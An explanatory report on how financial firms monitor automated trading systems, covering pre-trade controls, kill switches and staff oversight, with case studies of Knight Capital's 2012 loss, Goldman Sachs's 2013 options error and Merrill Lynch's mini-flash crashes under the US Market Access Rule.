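# Monitoring automated trading systems: how financial firms organise oversight and what evidence shows it works

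## How an automated order reaches the market and who watches it

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Fund managers and banks use it to buy or sell large holdings in small pieces. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, use it to quote prices in many markets at once. Because trading software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, firms use automatic limits, alerts and logs, and have staff watch it run. European and British rules require them to monitor it in real time. How much protection a control gives depends a good deal on where it sits in the path of an order.

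### The path of an order

An order begins with a decision to trade, which a portfolio manager may make or a program may derive from price data. If a program makes the decision, the first control comes before any order exists. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade association, recommends checking how old the last market data update is and how far the new price is from the previous one. If the data look wrong, the system should raise an alert and block orders while someone investigates. Without such a check, a program will keep trading on a frozen price.

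The trading decision becomes a parent order, which is the whole quantity to be filled. At this stage the order goes through its first pre-trade controls, the automatic checks it must pass before it leaves the firm. A maximum order size catches typing errors, which traders call fat-finger errors. A price tolerance rejects an order whose limit price is too far from the current market. FIA also wants systems to refuse any order in an instrument that has no size limit set, since an empty field could otherwise let through an order of any size.

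A slicing algorithm then cuts the parent order into child orders and releases them over minutes or hours, so that a large purchase does not drive up its own price. A router picks the exchange or other venue for each child order. Together they can turn one instruction into thousands of messages, so the main danger is repetition. A message throttle caps the number of messages per second. FIA insists that the throttle should never reject a cancellation, because a firm in trouble must be able to cancel its orders. A duplicate-order check blocks any new order identical to a recent one. The closest control in FIA's guidance is a limit on repeated executions. If the same order fills and re-enters the market a set number of times without human intervention, the system disables the strategy until an authorised person turns it back on. FIA lets the trading firm set the number, because a count that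 is normal for one strategy would indicate a malfunction in another.

A position limit caps how much the firm can hold, long or short, during the day. To be useful, it has to count working orders (those sent but not yet filled) as well as the shares the firm already owns. FIA calls this limit a "speed bump" because a single trading system often lacks full data on what the firm holds elsewhere.

The child order leaves through the firm's gateway, the last server it controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a study of ten principal trading firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that many ran their pre-trade controls at this internal level to stop orders in breach from leaving the firm. Beyond the gateway, a broker may apply its own limits, and the exchange may check size and price again before the order reaches the matching engine, which pairs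 buyers with sellers. The repetition is deliberate, since a trader's size limit reflects that trader's appetite for risk, a broker's limit protects the broker from its customer, and an exchange's limit protects the market price.

Having several layers of checks can also lead each party to rely on the next one's. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses for *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not stop every erroneous order.

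Once the order trades, the exchange sends an execution message back to the trading system. It can also send a drop copy, a separate record of the firm's activity on that exchange. Reconciliation compares the two. A mismatch means the firm's record of its position is wrong, and so is any position limit calculated from it. The value of the comparison depends on its timing, and in 2012 some exchanges delivered drop copies within microseconds while others delivered them at the end of the day.

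A kill switch, which can act at any point on an order's path, cancels a firm's outstanding orders and can stop it from sending new ones. FIA regards it as a last resort that good pre-trade controls may make redundant. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2018), which supervises banks, gives it more weight. It expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, assign their ownership, test how fast they work and write down who may restart trading. FIA's argument depends on all the other limits being set correctly, and a kill switch is meant for cases where they are not. FIA also describes the industry's controls as proven in past episodes of volatility, but it offers no figures and, as a trade association, has an interest in that conclusion.

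### An order 1,000 times too large

For each limit, a firm chooses whether a breach triggers a soft block, which is a warning that the trader can override, or a hard block, which the individual trader cannot override.

A trader means to buy 5,000 shares at $40, an order worth $200,000, but types 5,000 into a field that counts in thousands. The parent order is now for 5,000,000 shares, or $200 million. A soft block set at 50,000 shares puts a warning on the screen, but the trader sees several such warnings a day and clicks through this one too. A hard block set at 1,000,000 shares then rejects the order before any shares are bought.

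Now suppose the firm applies its hard block only to child orders. The slicing algorithm cuts the parent into 10,000 child orders of 500 shares, and each passes easily. The only remaining check is the position limit of 200,000 shares, which admits 400 child orders and rejects the next. If the algorithm sends ten a second and all of them fill, the firm reaches the limit in 40 seconds. It then owns $8 million of stock, 40 times what the trader wanted. If it sells the surplus 195,000 shares at a loss of 20 cents each, the slip costs $39,000.

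The position limit worked as configured, but the firm still lost money. The same limit would have blocked the order on entry if the firm had applied it to the whole parent order.

### Operational risk, market risk and model risk

The $39,000 is an operational loss, even though a price movement determined its size. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, defines operational risk in *Operational risk* (2026) as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from outside events. This includes legal risk but not strategic or reputational risk. The Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk* defines market risk as the risk of losses from movements in market prices. A trader who deliberately buys 5,000 shares that then fall in price has a market loss. When a loss involves both kinds of risk, as in most trading errors, the Committee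 has banks count it as operational when they calculate capital. Its catalogue of operational losses lists data-entry errors, software failures and "model / system misoperation".

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong, altered without approval or used for something it was not built for. Suppose the slicing algorithm relies on a forecast of trading volume that its designers fitted to large companies' shares, and a desk uses it to buy a small company's rarely traded shares. The algorithm may buy far too fast, even though its code has no bugs and the forecast works well for large companies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, states that a sound model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

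The Federal Reserve's guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it and, for now, generative and agentic AI. Under this definition, the volume forecast is a model, but an order-size limit and a slicer that sends 500 shares every second are not. A bank's model-risk team may therefore review only some parts of a trading system.

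Model risk and operational risk also overlap in banks' loss records. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), larger banks sort each operational loss into one of seven event types and attach one or more attributes. Model risk is one of those attributes, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *EC adopts delegated regulation on RTS on operational risk requirements under CRR*. A bank would record the misused volume forecast as an operational loss with the model risk attribute.

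### Three lines of defence and the monitoring staff

Banks divide control work into three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which identifies its own risks, runs the controls and reports what goes wrong. The second line is an independent risk function and compliance, which assess those risks separately and challenge the business's account of them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their work. The Basel Committee wrote this scheme for banks, and a principal trading firm with forty employees may apply it loosely or combine roles.

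Monitoring staff, who are assigned to watch trading systems and escalate or stop problems, can sit in either of the first two lines. Traders on the desk know what a strategy should be doing, see its profit and loss move, and can usually switch it off themselves. But they lose money if they stop a strategy that turns out to be working properly. For a similar reason, FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits whenever possible.

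Technology support staff watch connections, message queues and error logs. They may see a fault before anyone else but be unable to tell whether the resulting trades are wrong. The Basel scheme counts technology among the business's support functions, which puts these staff in the first line of defence.

An electronic-trading risk team watches limit breaches and alerts across many desks. Some firms place the team inside the business and others in the independent risk function. Its placement matters when a trader objects to being stopped. The PRA expects risk management to have the authority to challenge algorithmic trading and ultimately restrict it. If one unit includes staff from both the business and the risk function, the Basel Committee asks the bank to document who does which job.

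Compliance staff mostly carry out trade surveillance, which means searching order and trade records for signs of manipulation or other misconduct. They usually do this after the trade, so they are poorly placed to stop a runaway algorithm in its first minute. The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms understood algorithmic trading very well, while at others weak technical knowledge limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour. Some firms had only a few people to review a large volume of alerts.

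The FCA judged that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined or documented who owned them. The PRA's answer is an inventory in which the firm records, for every control, its owner, its current setting, who may change that setting, who receives its alerts, and whether it only notifies someone or changes what the algorithm does.

### Checking code before release and watching it in use

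Some oversight happens before an algorithm trades. The PRA expects a competent team that did not write the code to test it, and to record any material difference between the test environment and the live one. Many firms run new algorithms through simulated markets that include past periods of stress. The FCA found some of these simulations thorough and others unsophisticated or too narrow in the scenarios they covered.

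Testing checks whether the code does what its designers intended under conditions they thought of. Monitoring in use has to deal with other problems, including bad data, a mistyped quantity, a setting that someone changed that morning, or another algorithm at the same firm trading against this one. In the invented example every program worked as designed, so no test of the slicing algorithm would have found a defect. FINRA's *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015), guidance from the self-regulator of American brokers, recommends supervision at both stages. It also suggests that a firm release a new strategy at limited size, watch it in real time and increase the size only as results confirm the design. Several of the firms in the FCA's review used small pilot trades in a similar way.

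Model-risk practice makes the same division under other names. Validation, which generally comes before first use, examines a model's assumptions and compares its outputs with real outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as markets and products change. It can run on a cycle of weeks or months, so it will not catch in time an algorithm that goes wrong and does its damage within minutes.

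Checks before release were not enough in 2012. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and all of the exchanges that the Chicago Fed interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. A few firms said they adjusted old code and put it into live trading within minutes. At one firm, a code fix after one incident introduced the bug that caused a second. The sample was small and the interviews are old, so the proportions are weak evidence about firms today.

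### Software first, people second

When US trading still ran on paper, clerks took orders by telephone, wrote them down and passed them on. They knew roughly where the market stood and could query an order that looked absurd. Automated trading removed the clerks and, with them, this check. To act on an alert, a person has to notice it, judge whether it is real, find out which algorithm is responsible and decide what to do. Knight Capital, an American market maker, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. At that average rate, a five-minute telephone call to find the right engineer would have cost about $49 million. The Chicago Fed recommended automatic controls at every step, with people overseeing them.

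Each pre-trade check delays the order slightly. Most of the trading firms in the Chicago interviews that built their own systems admitted to applying fewer of these checks to some strategies to save time.

People still have to catch problems that stay within the limits. One exchange told the Chicago researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply, but not one that slowly built up a position. Each order in such a sequence can be acceptable in both size and price. People also have to weigh the risks of stopping. Cancelling every order may leave a firm with only one side of a hedge in place, and FIA leaves automatic cancellation after a lost connection optional because it can increase risk as well as reduce it. Restarting also requires judgement, and the PRA expects that decision to be made manually.

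To judge how oversight performed in any trading failure, one has to establish which control or person detected the problem, how soon, and with what power to stop it. Detection time is measured from the first wrong order, which may come well before the first alert that anyone reads. Power means what the person on duty could do at that moment without asking permission, regardless of what the firm's policy allowed someone more senior to do.

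## Knight Capital, 2012: warnings that nobody was assigned to read

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital noticed within minutes of the market's opening that something was wrong with the firm's trading, but the faulty trading continued for about 45 minutes. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The most detailed public record of the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explained why it was imposing a $12 million penalty on the firm.

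Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw objected that the SEC measured Knight against a rule and did not try to explain why its engineers acted as they did. Aviation has separate accident investigators for that purpose, but electronic trading does not. The objection is fair. The SEC's order is good evidence of what Knight's tools could and could not do, but much weaker evidence of what the people using them saw and thought.

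### A retired function on one server

Knight's order router, SMARS, turned parent orders into child orders and sent them to market. Its code included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. It did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so it did not discover that the function would no longer stop when an order was full.

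In 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, due to start on 1 August. Orders for the program carried a flag (a yes-or-no setting in the order message), and Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it would have been harmless if the new code had replaced the old code on every server, as Knight intended.

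Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring one to check SMARS deployments, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for deploying code.

Some retellings differ from the SEC's account of how the server was missed. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a deployment script failed silently. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives the same detail but relies partly on what its author calls "second- or third-hand" information from insiders. It also puts the number of servers at ten. The SEC's account, which mentions no script, is the safer one to rely on.

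When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the server bought them in lots of 100, five purchases completed the order, but with the counter gone the server kept buying. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass that information to SMARS.

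Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All three checks came before SMARS, the last system before the market. The customers' orders passed them because nothing was wrong with those orders, and SMARS multiplied them afterwards. One control, a price tolerance, carried through to the child orders. It did not cover the customers' orders involved here, which had arrived before the open for the opening auction, and it could not have caught an order that repeated at an ordinary price.

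### About $10 million a minute

Defective Power Peg code turned 212 small retail parent orders into over 4 million executions, an average of almost 19,000 per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Knight then had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold short. The next day it announced a loss of $440 million (Popper, 2012), which the SEC later put at more than $460 million. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, $460 million comes to $10.2 million a minute. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* gives its pre-tax earnings for 2011 as $187 million, which the firm would have lost in a little over 18 minutes at that rate.

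Knight's own trades probably caused part of the damage by moving prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 symbols but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, so Knight was left with nearly all of its positions. On 6 August a group of investors agreed to invest $400 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) said that without the money, a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

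The average of $10.2 million a minute probably overstates the cost of the first few minutes. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, reported that New York Stock Exchange volume that morning was 12 percent above the previous week's average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, and was close to normal by 10:15. These figures include everyone's trading, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's.

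### 97 emails and a screen without limits

The first sign of trouble was a series of emails that another internal system sent to a group of Knight staff. They began at about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed customer orders that were eligible for the new program but meant for pre-market trading. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

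Knight had not designed emails of this type as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "ninety-seven automated alerts" and recommends more discipline in sorting alerts by urgency. That misplaces the fault, because sorting alerts has to be somebody's job, and the SEC describes no such job at Knight for these emails.

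Even an attentive reader might have dismissed the emails. The text referred to a function that Knight had not used for nine years, and "disabled" could easily have sounded normal. Allspaw asked on Kitchen Soap whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC does not say, but its remark that staff generally ignored "these types of messages" suggests they were not unusual. If similar emails arrived every morning, these 97 would not have stood out.

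Knight monitored risk during trading mainly through PMON, a screen that showed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff looked at it at the open and saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. But PMON generated no automated alerts about the firm's exposure. It also didn't display the limits for each account, so a viewer had to know a limit from memory to see that the firm had broken it. It lagged and gave inaccurate figures under heavy volume, when staff most needed it. And it was not connected to order entry, so it could not stop an order.

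The surplus trades from the eighth server accumulated in the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled parent order. The surplus trades went there because their parent orders had already been filled. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million, but had not linked it to any automatic control. Knight's final positions, long and short together, came to $6.65 billion. At the average rate of growth, the account would have passed its limit in about one second.

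Staff could see that the firm was accumulating shares it did not want, but because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell which system was buying them.

In one of Knight's trading groups, certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Neither SMARS nor the 33 Account had anything similar.

### No rule for disconnecting

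New York Stock Exchange floor officials also noticed quickly and telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble finding which system was at fault. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees sent worried messages to managers in the first minutes. People therefore noticed the problem within around five minutes of the first wrong order, but stopping the orders took about 40 minutes more.

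Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. Staff may at first have wrongly suspected new trading algorithms and switched those off, according to the second-hand account in *The Knight Capital Disaster*.

At some point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the last working version is a common response to trouble after a software release, and as Allspaw points out, few engineers would find it surprising. Here it made things worse, because the old version contained Power Peg and orders carrying the reused flag were still coming in. Those orders now set off the same runaway buying and selling on these seven servers too. To make the rollback work, Knight would also have had to block the flagged orders, which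 required a diagnosis the team did not yet have. The SEC gives no time for the rollback, so there is no way to tell whether it caused the peak in volume at 9:58.

Staff would not have needed to diagnose the fault to disconnect SMARS. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that executives typically have a single command that halts trading, and that they could not understand why Knight had not used one. The public record does not establish whether Knight had such a command. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, but Knight could have had the command without the procedures. Accounts also differ on who ended the episode. In the second-hand account, Knight used a kill switch at 10:15, while in the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange decided to shut Knight off after several calls.

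Knight's managers may have hesitated to stop trading because the firm was a market maker. Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, told Fortune (2012) that market makers have to stay in the market, whereas other high-speed traders can stop for a while. The obligation had an exception for major errors, but someone still had to decide that this error qualified. Without a written rule to follow, that person would have been taking one of the country's largest market makers offline on the first day of a new program, without knowing what had caused the error.

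Halting trading early can also look like a mistake afterwards. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 because of a technical fault. Allspaw and three colleagues considered this a model response because managers had accepted a definite loss to avoid a worse one. The *New York Times* turned down their article and ran a piece that treated the halt as unnecessary. Kill switches have since become common. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, found that the trading firms they interviewed between 2017 and 2020 generally had them. But a switch does not remove the hesitation to stop trading unless the firm has also decided who may use it and when.

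### Which remedies needed a person

The SEC named several measures that could have prevented or limited the loss. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight. Moore, Morris and Sim (1998), in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, argued from three studies that when people think about how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to imagine someone acting differently. They then try to correct employees' behaviour rather than change the technology or the organisation. At Knight, the obvious person to focus on is the technician who missed a server.

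The SEC thought a second reviewer could have found the missed server with a simple double-check, which would have taken a few minutes and prevented the entire loss. Allspaw replies that no review guarantees safety. That is true of a search for subtle bugs in a large program, but it matters less here because the reviewer only had to confirm that eight machines held the same code. The reviewer would have had to look at the servers themselves. If there really was a script that wrongly reported success, a reviewer who read only its output would have approved the work. A program that compared the code on every server would have worked just as well as a person.

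**Emails wired into monitoring.** Software could have sent the 97 emails to a monitored screen, but a person would still have had to know what Power Peg was, or find someone who did, and then realise that a server was running old code. That person would also have needed the authority to keep flagged orders away from SMARS on the program's first morning. Eighty-nine minutes was plenty of time for this. Of the four measures, this one depended most on a person, and its success is the hardest to predict because nobody outside Knight knows how many similar but harmless emails its staff received.

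Knight had no control that compared the child orders leaving SMARS with the parent orders entering it. Software can make this comparison without human involvement. For a customer order of 500 shares, it would block any child order that took the total above 500, whatever the cause. This control would have kept the loss trivial and continued to work after the rollback, and Knight's systems already held the information it needed.

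A later code change could have disabled a new check inside the router. Knight once had a similar control, the counter in Power Peg, which stopped working when Knight moved it in 2005. For this reason, a reader commenting on Kitchen Soap as JC argued for separate risk gateways between the router and the market. JC said this was not hindsight, because the SEC's market access rule had already called for controls there in 2010.

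**An automatic capital limit.** This too works without a person present, although someone has to choose the number beforehand. If enforced automatically, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped trading almost at once. It might also have stopped trading on normal mornings, because the account routinely held unmatched positions. A firm-wide limit would have had to leave room for Knight's normal business, which handled a tenth of US share trading. If Knight had set that limit at $500 million, the unwanted positions would have reached it in about three and a half minutes at their average rate of growth. Knight would have lost about $35 million by then, assuming losses grew in proportion to positions. The limit would also have needed more timely data than PMON's, because delayed figures would have triggered it late.

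The SEC also wanted clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Unlike the automatic controls, this remedy needed a person, and several people were in a position to act. If someone had disconnected SMARS at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange's call, Knight would have lost about $100 million at the average rate, and probably less because the losses started slowly. That is far more than it would have lost with either automatic control, but disconnecting SMARS then would still have prevented most of the loss, and it required no understanding of Power Peg.

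### The $7.5 million loss ten months earlier

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when its Lead Market Making desk generated automated quotes from test data. The firm had used the data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and the desk was still using it when trading began on Monday morning.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after receiving an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders, and it still could not test whether a system was running on stale data. The SEC concluded that Knight limited its responses to preventing the exact problem from happening again.

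Allspaw sees hindsight here as well, since anyone can search a firm's past after a disaster and find an event that looks like a warning. The 2011 and 2012 losses had different causes, which is a good reason not to treat the first as a prediction of the second. But the SEC's criticism is hard to dismiss because one of Knight's own repairs was to make a system stop quoting after an execution, so that it could not keep repeating a bad trade while people looked for the cause. SMARS could not have stopped after every execution, because filling a customer's order often takes several, but it could have stopped once the order was full.

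Knight's formal reviews missed the same gap. In 2011 its compliance department led an assessment of the firm's controls, in which staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order.

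## The US Market Access Rule: automatic limits and personal certification

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) had applied to Knight Capital for about a year when the firm failed in August 2012. This federal rule covers any broker that can send orders directly to a US stock or options exchange, or to an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers). The broker must check orders automatically before they reach the market, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

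The SEC was especially worried about "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identifier without passing their orders through any of the broker's checks. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, the SEC imagined a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault took two minutes to detect, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total.

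### Checks the software has to make

*§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines market access in paragraph (a). Paragraph (b) requires a documented system of controls and supervision that is "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. This wording lets a broker for small investors set up different controls from a broker for high-speed traders. Paragraph (c) lists what every system must include.

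The first item is a financial limit. A broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. Like a position limit, this check must count orders sent as well as trades completed. Counting every open order in full overstates the risk of strategies that cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers discount open orders by the likelihood that they will trade. This discount can introduce model risk, and a broker that uses it must keep checking the underlying model.

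Brokers can also divide a customer's limit between exchanges. A customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 on each. Even if the customer uses no credit on four of them, the broker can't raise the limit on the fifth, because the check on each exchange has to work as if the customer had used the full limit on the others.

The software must also reject orders that appear erroneous in price or size, or that appear to duplicate other orders, checking order by order "or over a short period of time". Checking over a short period matters for failures like Knight's, in which each child order looked normal. Brokers objected that software cannot easily tell a duplicate from a deliberate repeat. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider each customer's type of business and trading history.

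Paragraph (c) also requires checks for legal compliance. Software must block orders that break pre-trade rules, such as those on trading halts, and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. Only authorised people may use the trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately but may search them for manipulation later.

### What the rule asks of people

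Paragraph (d) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may use risk software from an independent supplier or an exchange, but not from the customer whose orders the software checks, because the SEC thought that such a customer would in effect be policing itself. The broker's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only they may decide to change a limit during the day. A broker can assign some legal checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end investor better, but the broker that assigns the checks remains responsible for them.

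The rule gives staff the means to watch and intervene, but it does not require a firm to have anyone watch its algorithms while they trade. In this respect it relies more on software than the European rules do.

Under paragraph (e), the broker must review the controls at least once a year and promptly fix any problems. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review was done. Some brokers wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to certify instead, and others called the requirement burdensome. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible, and it hoped the requirement would make business and compliance staff talk to each other. Paragraph (f) lets the SEC grant exemptions.

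A chief executive is unlikely to know the price tolerance on an options desk, so the reliability of the certification depends on the testing behind it. The rule largely lets the firm decide both the limits and the depth of the review. Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch had the required kinds of control, but these did not stop the errors.

### Goldman Sachs, August 2013: staff lifted the blocks

On the morning of 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman used an engine to match its own indications of interest with customers' orders. According to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, these indications were supposed to stay inside the engine until it found a match. When the SEC (2015) announced a $7 million settlement, it said a configuration error in new software had turned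 the indications into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Goldman's price checks used much wider bands before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that bands similar to the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the orders.

A second control, electronic circuit breakers, at first blocked outgoing options orders whenever the message rate passed a set level. But an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, kept lifting the blocks until two minutes after the market opened, according to SEC Actions. Goldman had stopped creating the orders and begun cancelling them before the open.

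ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reported that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling Mission Control. The employee lifted the blocks without authorisation from the options traders. A Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), adds that the employee believed they had the authority and that nobody objected. Goldman had a policy on the circuit breakers, but the SEC found that it had not circulated the policy properly and that the responsible staff did not fully understand it.

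About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the open. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Knight received far less of this relief a year earlier.

The Goldman case is evidence that monitoring staff do not always add protection. Goldman's software had already stopped the orders when a person let them through, whereas Knight's staff lacked a clear procedure for stopping the system. More people in Mission Control would not necessarily have helped, because the unit did not know about the new system. Requiring a trader's approval before anyone lifted a block might have helped, because the traders were more likely to recognise that the orders were wrong.

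The SEC also found problems with Goldman's capital threshold that were unrelated to the $1 orders. The firm calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, left some business units out of the calculation for several months, and had no automatic way to shut off orders if it exceeded the threshold. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $307 million in the 30 minutes between calculations.

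### Merrill Lynch, 2012 to 2014: limits too high to bind

Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Merrill had hard blocks on the number of shares in an order, its value and its limit price, and a check for duplicate orders. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the size limit was 5 million shares, so an order equal to 63 days of trading could have passed. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

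Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the limits, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, on SEC Actions. High limits suit a trading business because they rarely interrupt customers' legitimate orders. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 percent in under two seconds. Even a limit of 5 million shares would have allowed an order more than ten times as large.

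Another crash happened on 17 May 2013, after a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko with less than a minute of trading left. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's systems and made the crash worse by sending a second order for 150,000 shares, using an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01, according to Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016). The exchanges cancelled all trades at or below $87.56. A size limit of 50,000 shares would have rejected both orders on entry.

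Merrill had plenty of warning, since it filed more than 200 petitions over clearly erroneous trades between July 2011 and October 2014, or about five a month. The exchanges found that the firm did not regularly review whether its controls against such orders were effective. SEC Actions recounts that Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed that the controls were functioning as expected but did not consider whether the limits were too high. Knight's 2011 assessment had a similar weakness.

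The chief executive's certification did not prevent this. The SEC found that Merrill breached the certification requirement in 2013 and 2014. It fined the firm $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, and announced no charge against an individual. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings. A chief executive who asks only whether the controls work can truthfully be told that they do, even if a limit never stops an order. It is more useful to ask how often each limit rejected an order in the past year and which known errors got through.

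### What the rule did to trading costs

In *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov used a natural experiment to measure one effect of the rule. They compared trading before and after 30 November 2011, when the SEC put the last part of the rule into effect. That part required brokers to check orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them to market.

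The sample was 120 US stocks, split equally between large, medium and small companies, over four months around the change. The regressions in the *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* control for share price, volatility, turnover, the general trend and lasting differences between stocks.

The new checks slowed orders down and drove out of the market some of the strategies that depended most on speed. The share of trades that hit a new quote about 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Firms quoting prices therefore had more time to update them when news arrived, before a faster trader could buy or sell at the old price.

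This reduced their losses to faster traders. The study measures these losses by price impact, which is how far the market price moves in the direction of a trade shortly after it. Fifteen seconds after a trade, price impact fell by 0.007 percent of the share price, or about $7 on a trade of $100,000. The reduction was about $10 for small companies and $2 for large ones. Effective spreads, which measure what investors pay to trade immediately, also fell. Realised spreads, which measure what the quoting firms keep after the price has moved, did not change. This suggests competition made those firms pass the savings on to investors.

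To check whether the end of the year could explain the result, the study repeated its main test around 30 November 2012, when no such rule took effect, and found no significant change. It also compared medium and small US stocks with Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States, and found that liquidity improved in the US stocks relative to the Canadian ones. This comparison used a cruder measure of trading costs because the Canadian data were daily, and it did not cover large US companies because they had no good Canadian matches. The evidence that the rule made trading cheaper is fairly strong, though each saving was small.

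The improvement in spreads came from the delay, so it is not evidence that the rule reduced operational losses. A check that caught no errors but took just as long would probably have had the same effect. The failures at Knight and Goldman, and Merrill's 15 disruptions, all came after November 2011. They show that the rule did not eliminate such errors, but not how many it prevented.

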